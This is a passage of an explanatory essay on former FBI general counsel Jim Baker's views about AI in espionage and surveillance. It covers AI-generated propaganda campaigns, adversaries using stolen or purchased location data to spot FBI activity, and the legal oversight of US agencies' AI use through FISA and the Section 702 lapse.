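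A far more visible operation did not depend on profiles. In March 2026 Explosive Media, an outlet based in Tehran, began posting AI-generated videos in English in which Lego-style figures mocked President Trump's handling of the war with Iran. RRM Canada, the Canadian government's unit for tracking foreign information operations, estimates in its report *Explosive Media* that at least 83 million users saw the videos that month, and probably 200 million. The report also calls the 83 million "views", so far fewer people may have seen them. RRM Canada considers the outlet likely linked to Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's supreme leader on the country's top security council, though Explosive Media says it is independent.

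Analysts credited the videos' success to humor and to the worldwide familiarity of Lego. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reached a similar conclusion in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) about two networks on X that also spread AI-generated material. Their posts seemed meant to amuse people more than to convince them, and ISD found no proof that a state was behind the networks. The posts reached a huge audience, but view counts don't measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

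OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other operations, each run through a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, while the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread beyond one platform. OpenAI had an interest in the matter because a related network was spreading false claims about the company.

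OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, helps explain the contrast. Some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, so although AI makes propaganda cheap to produce, it did not seem to determine how many people saw a post.

### Spotting the FBI at work

Baker also argued that foreign governments had stolen so much data about daily life in the United States that they probably had a reasonable picture of normal behavior in many places. They could use it to spot unusual activity and so detect FBI surveillance, undercover operations and informants. He expected China and Russia to try this in Washington, New York or Silicon Valley whenever they had an important operation to protect. For instance, months of phone location data from a few streets might reveal a group of phones that appears only when a certain diplomat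 goes out.

Baker was extending an argument by Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had written about facial recognition in China. Deeks reasoned that if the Chinese government can recognize everyone on the street, it can easily follow American intelligence officers. It may also be able to use patterns of movement to identify Chinese citizens who work with them. Baker thought Americans would face a similar problem at home. It should be milder, because the Chinese government controls the cameras in Beijing, while a foreign service in Washington has to steal or buy its data.

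The Sinaloa drug cartel had already done something similar in 2018. A hacker working for the cartel obtained an FBI official's phone records and used Mexico City's surveillance cameras to help find and kill FBI informants, according to Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025). The Justice Department's inspector general disclosed the case in June 2025. HSToday's *Sinaloa Hack of FBI Phone Part of 'Existential' Tech Surveillance Threat* (2025) quotes the inspector general's finding that other compromises of this kind had affected FBI operations and threatened the safety of the bureau's sources. Accounts of the cartel case mention neither AI nor a foreign state, so the method can be dangerous without either.

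AI would mainly save labor. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former CIA officer in the agency's journal, points out that nearly all surveillance data is innocuous. Security services used to need many people to find the few signs of espionage in it. An AI system could search it automatically. If an intelligence officer under surveillance brushed past a stranger, for example, the system could flag a possible handover, identify the stranger by face and start following them.

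Mulligan also sees limits. He doubts that any system could distinguish an intelligence officer leaving a hidden message in a paper cup from the many people who drop cups in every city every day. But a security service can inspect every cup dropped by someone it already suspects, so he expects an officer's cover to matter more than ever.

He was writing about American officers abroad, and more about what AI should soon make possible than about known cases, but the same reasoning applies to the FBI. A foreign service that searched all of Washington for odd behavior would get mostly false alarms. It would do much better following an agent or informant whose name it already had, and stolen personnel records can supply names.

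Mulligan recommends that CIA officers use AI to tailor their approach to a possible recruit, citing the study by Salvi and colleagues six months before its correction. But recruiting a spy is very different from winning a short online debate. An officer may spend months on one person, and learning of a debt or grievance could matter more than any choice of words. The persuasion experiments do not test this, so Baker's fear may be more justified for recruitment than for propaganda.

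### Location data for sale

During the 2026 war with Iran, adversaries used data about Americans' movements against US forces. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and 13 other members of Congress published written answers from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The command said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. It did not name the adversaries.

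This data comes from the advertising business. Apple's and Google's systems give each phone a unique number for advertisers, and data brokers sell location records tied to that number. According to the lawmakers' letter, journalists obtained a free sample from an American broker in 2024 and found 12,313 devices that appeared to spend time at or near military sites in Germany. In April 2026 the military had still not disabled the advertising number on the phones it issued in the region.

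The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reported that a US official believed actors linked to Iran had used advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. Someone had also sent waves of requests to mobile networks in the region to locate particular roaming phones, and a researcher traced at least some of the blocked requests to an Iranian operator. Iran and its allies hit several hotels during the war and injured some American contractors and personnel, but it is unclear whether phone data led them there. A US official told the newspaper that any claim that tracking played a significant role was "a departure from the facts". Iran could also have used human spotters or careless Facebook posts by personnel.

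These reports support Baker's general warning, but they concern troops in a war zone, not FBI agents in Washington, and they do not mention AI. *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026) gives a clearer example of AI use. MizarVision, a Chinese company, uses AI to sort Western and Chinese data so it can catalog activity at American bases in the Middle East and track ships and aircraft.

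Sherman also warns military planners not to assume that an adversary has only the data it has hacked. Baker wrote mostly about theft, and the protections he wanted for 5G devices would not stop companies from selling data legally. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman who signed the letter, has proposed banning technology companies from selling data about government employees. His ban would not cover the rest of the population, whose movements make up most of the normal activity that Baker expected foreign services to study.

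## How US agencies may use AI, and who checks them

Baker wanted American agencies to use AI on the data they already held, including data about Americans, and he counted on the law and outside overseers to restrain them. He appears never to have written a full essay on the subject, but his views are fairly consistent across a panel discussion, his Lawfare series and a 2019 essay on encryption.

### Searching the FBI's own files

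Baker discussed this most fully in June 2018, on the panel recorded in Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018). The FBI had gathered a lot of material from many sources, including electronic surveillance, and he thought AI could search it for patterns and relationships. He said the benefits might be huge, but he was sure the government was not yet ready for the privacy and constitutional questions.

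He did not spell those questions out, but an obvious one is how the FBI may use wiretap recordings after it collects them. A judge who approves a wiretap considers one target and one purpose. If the FBI later runs the recordings, along with thousands of others, through a system that looks for suspicious patterns, it may learn things about people whom no judge considered.

Susan Hennessey, a former National Security Agency (NSA) lawyer on the same panel, thought AI could also protect privacy, because fewer employees would have to look at personal information. Whether she is right depends on what counts as an intrusion. If a machine scans someone's messages without flagging anything, that person has probably lost little privacy. But the machine may also flag someone whom no human analyst would have noticed.

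### Black-box AI and bias

In his first Lawfare essay, Baker called an AI system explainable if a person can understand what it did and why, and he used the term "black-box AI" for systems that people cannot understand. He called a system ethical if it has no unacceptable bias. Bias might come from the programmers, the training data they chose, or a source that nobody recognizes at first. His examples included software that matches a face on surveillance video to a mug shot, and software that rates one person as more likely than another to commit a crime.

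Baker described black-box systems as the opposite of both explainable and ethical ones. That goes too far, because a black box may be fair even if it is hard to tell. He did recognize that people can fully understand a system and find it biased.

At Brookings, Baker gave practical reasons for insisting on explainable AI. "We don't want to show up in court with bad AI," he said, and he worried that a bad algorithm would send the FBI's limited staff after the wrong people. He wanted agencies to buy only products they understood and could defend to judges, Congress and the public. Rivals might be less careful and accept harm to innocent people in exchange for a useful result, which would pressure the United States to keep up. Baker thought explainable AI would probably win in the long run, but he did not say why.

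An audience member then pointed out that reading a deep-learning system's code does not reveal enough about its behavior, and asked whether audits could help. Baker conceded that people might never fully understand how such systems work. He could not say whether that was acceptable, and called for a public debate and a set of principles, perhaps written into law. This leaves a major gap in his position, because a strict rule against black boxes could keep agencies from using some of the most capable systems.

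Hennessey also saw a problem with audits, because people who design both a system and its audits are likely to miss the same things in both. That is a good argument for outside reviewers, whom Baker had come to favor after an experience early in the war on terrorism.

### Total Information Awareness

Around 2002 John Poindexter, a retired admiral, asked to meet Baker and a few others from the Justice Department. Poindexter ran the Pentagon office behind Total Information Awareness, a research program to find terrorists by analyzing large amounts of data about people's activities. According to Baker's third essay, officials were terrified that undiscovered terrorist cells were operating in the country. The program would look for patterns of behavior and relationships that might expose them, and the FBI and other agencies would follow up with traditional investigations. Baker did not recall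 Poindexter mentioning AI, but was sure the program would eventually have used it.

Poindexter brought up privacy himself and said he wanted to build strong protections into his systems from the start. Baker's side agreed the program would need them and offered to help design them.

But Poindexter had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him on charges that involved lying to Congress, but an appeals court reversed the convictions. Baker found him thoughtful and well-meaning, but the wrong person for the job. Baker wrote that the program was doomed once the public learned of Poindexter's role and of the program's seal, which showed an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid. Congress cut off its funding in 2003.

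Baker concluded that Poindexter had been right to want safeguards "overseen by outside entities" that could review his work and hold him accountable. Leaders' good intentions were not enough, because the public could not check them and the next director might not share them.

Baker mostly blames the man and the logo, but the idea itself also had a serious flaw. Suppose 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million people, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will find 990 of the terrorists but also flag about three million innocent people, roughly 3,000 for every terrorist it finds. Privacy protections can limit what happens to those people, but they do not make the leads more accurate.

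### Encryption and metadata

Baker made his most specific proposal for agency AI in *Rethinking Encryption* (2019), after changing his mind about "going dark". Officials use the term for the decline in their technical ability to carry out lawful surveillance, which is partly due to encryption.

In 2016, as the FBI's general counsel, Baker led the legal effort to get into an iPhone used by one of the terrorists who attacked San Bernardino, California. The dispute with Apple ended without a clear ruling when the FBI found a third party that could open the phone. Baker still stood by that work in 2019, but he had expected the case to persuade Congress to change the law, and it had not. No statute clearly allowed a court to make a company rewrite its software so that the government could read a customer's data. Investigators with a valid warrant might therefore receive only an encrypted file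 that neither they nor the company could open.

Baker had also grown more worried about cyberattacks, especially from China. Equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was good, relatively cheap and already installed around the world. Even if the United States kept it out of its own networks, Americans who communicated abroad would send data across it. China might then be able to copy the data, alter it or cut it off. Huawei denied that it would cooperate with China, but Baker thought security planners should consider what an adversary could do as well as what it said it would do. Encryption protects against copying and tampering, but not against someone shutting the equipment down.

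Baker concluded that the FBI and other agencies should become some of the strongest supporters of encryption. Attorney General William Barr had argued the opposite in a speech that July. Barr said warrant-proof encryption created "law-free zones" for drug cartels, terrorists and people who exploit children. As Baker understood him, Barr wanted society to accept somewhat weaker cybersecurity in return for protection from these criminals.

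Baker agreed that encryption had real victims. He was confident that engineers could build a way in for the police, but he knew of no design that would also meet the needs of cybersecurity, privacy and American business. He thought Barr had badly understated the foreign threat by concentrating on crime. Baker admitted that there was no accepted way to quantify cyber risk, and that law enforcement had not produced enough data on the cases encryption had harmed.

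Later events mostly supported Baker's view. In late 2024, US officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into several American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. But the hackers had not needed Huawei equipment, and the FBI continued to prefer encryption that companies could open under a court order.

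Baker wrote that if agencies had to give up some message content, they should get better at analyzing metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when. They would increasingly do this with machine learning and other AI tools. He conceded that metadata is a poor substitute for content because it rarely proves criminal intent or reveals exactly what a spy is plotting. A phone record can show that two people spoke every night for a week, but not what they said. Metadata is better for producing leads, though a search of the whole population would run into the same problem as Total Information Awareness.

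Baker added that *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case, would complicate the legal position. The FBI had obtained more than four months of location records for a robbery suspect's phone without a warrant. Under older rulings, people had little constitutional protection for information they had given to a company. The Court voted five to four not to extend those rulings to long-term location records, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. The government now generally needs a warrant to get them.

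*Carpenter* poses a problem for Baker's proposal because the Court was concerned about what records reveal when combined, and the purpose of using AI is to make them reveal more. More effective analysis therefore strengthens the argument that the government should have obtained a warrant first. But the Court said it was not considering "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security", so the ruling may restrict criminal investigations more than the counterintelligence work that Baker knew best.

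### When the safeguards failed

Baker ended his third essay by saying that American officials are "constrained by law in ways adversaries are not". His first essay listed the laws and officials that constrain FBI counterintelligence. The officials include the overseers of the FISA process, the director of national intelligence, and the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. He explained that the rules are strict partly because of past abuses, such as the FBI's investigation of Martin Luther King Jr. in the 1960s.

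The comparison with China, Russia and Iran is fair, but it sets a low standard. Two serious failures of these safeguards happened during Baker's career.

The first concerned Stellar Wind, a secret program that President George W. Bush authorized after September 11. Among other things, it collected and analyzed large amounts of telephone and internet metadata to find people connected to al-Qaeda. Bush had bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose presiding judge insisted on a screening system to keep information from his warrantless surveillance out of ordinary FISA applications. The Washington Post later reported that in 2004 Baker warned the presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that the screening had failed because the government had not shared the necessary information. The court had relied on an insider to learn that its safeguard was not working.

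The second failure came to light in March 2020. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim in a FISA application. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, selected 29 applications from eight field offices, all for surveillance of "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents). The FBI could not find the files for four of them. Horowitz's staff found apparent errors or poorly supported claims in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst.

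Lawfare's *Jim Baker on FISA Errors*, the page for Baker's podcast on the findings, calls the report "shocking". The applications dated from October 2014 to September 2019, and Baker was the FBI's general counsel for more than three of those five years. The sample was not random, and the department later judged only a few of the errors to be material. Still, the lawyers and agents who were supposed to check every allegation had missed many mistakes.

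AI could make such mistakes harder to find. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Ashley Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, argues that AI shifts power from agency lawyers to engineers. The engineers decide which outcomes a system should favor, so they make choices with legal consequences even if they have no legal training. A lawyer can ask a human analyst to explain a conclusion, but finding out what an algorithm took into account is much harder. If a contractor built the system, the lawyer may not even be able to learn whether its training data included material the government collected illegally.

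Deeks also points to an earlier case, which did not involve this kind of AI, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood the NSA's surveillance tools and misinformed the court about them. This is a problem for Baker's account of the system, which relies heavily on a lawyer's duty of candor, because a lawyer who does not understand a tool can mislead a judge in good faith.

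If an AI system flags someone as a likely foreign agent, the FBI could put the system's score in its file. But if nobody can explain the score, neither the lawyers nor the judge can tell whether it is evidence of anything. The FISA process therefore needs explainable AI, or at least independent evidence for what the AI suggests.

Deeks wants lawyers, ethicists and intelligence officers to insist on working closely with the engineers. Lawyers can use AI too, so the shift she describes may be less one-sided than she fears. A program that compared each claim in an application with the supporting documents might have caught many of the errors Horowitz found.

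### What agencies use AI for

An early case shows why agencies find AI attractive. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency asked a small company to use AI to map the networks that distribute fentanyl. According to Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, the project, called SABLE SPEAR, identified twice as many companies engaged in illicit activity as older methods had, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities. The figures don't show how many of these findings were correct. If most were wrong, investigators would have wasted their time on bad leads, as Baker feared.

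According to The Bulwark's opinion article *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, NSA analysts used Anthropic's Mythos, one of the most capable commercial models, to look for weaknesses in classified American networks until June 2026. The article says the Trump administration then forced the company to pull the model back, and blames a political feud. Using AI to find network weaknesses is easier to reconcile with Baker's principles than using it to search for suspects. An engineer can test whether a reported weakness is real without knowing how the model found it, and a false alarm does not put an innocent person under investigation.

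The rules for such work are loose. The first Trump administration gave intelligence agencies an ethics framework for AI, which Reason describes as more a "living guide" than a checklist. The Biden administration added chief AI officers and more formal risk management. In 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum that may exempt intelligence agencies from safeguards that apply elsewhere in the government. Intelligence agencies must still follow the Constitution and surveillance law, but those rules deal mostly with how agencies collect and use information, and much less with the quality of an algorithm.

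### The overseers since Section 702 lapsed

Section 702, the part of FISA that covers foreigners abroad, lapsed on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *Key spy power on verge of lapsing after Trump appoints Bill Pulte* reported that President Trump had chosen Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence, and that Democrats refused to renew the law while he held the post. Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, has since replaced him.

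Collection continued. The surveillance court had approved the program for another year on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on surveillance. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire and that the court still supervises them. If a company refuses to cooperate, the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt.

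But the public knows little about what the court found. In a March opinion, the judge identified serious problems with the filtering tools agencies use when searching the collected data, according to Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The government was supposed to publish the opinion by 13 September. It still had not done so in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community.

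The fight over renewal centers on these searches. The program also picks up foreigners' conversations with Americans, and the FBI can search for those without a warrant. By the bureau's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI was following the rules better but called continued oversight "critical", California Insider reported. The outlet also quoted a House member who said the FBI had "no idea" how many searches it had run. If a filtering tool can bring up an American's messages without recording a search, the official count will be too low.

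The government wants Congress to restore the law quickly and says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement. Himes has said that if Congress waits, it will pass "a very different 702". As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal in the annual defense bill.

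A warrant requirement might not cover the use of AI that Baker had in mind. One version would require a warrant when an official searches the data using a name or another term that identifies an American. An AI system could scan the whole database for suspicious patterns without anyone entering such a term, and produce a list that includes Americans. Congress would have to decide whether that counts as a search. More than 25 civil society groups also want to stop agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers. Such purchases would give AI systems material that no court had reviewed.

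If Congress does nothing before the current orders expire in March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, as it does for other FISA surveillance. That would give the court more control than it has now. But in June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could allow surveillance without the court's approval, as Bush's authorization of Stellar Wind did.
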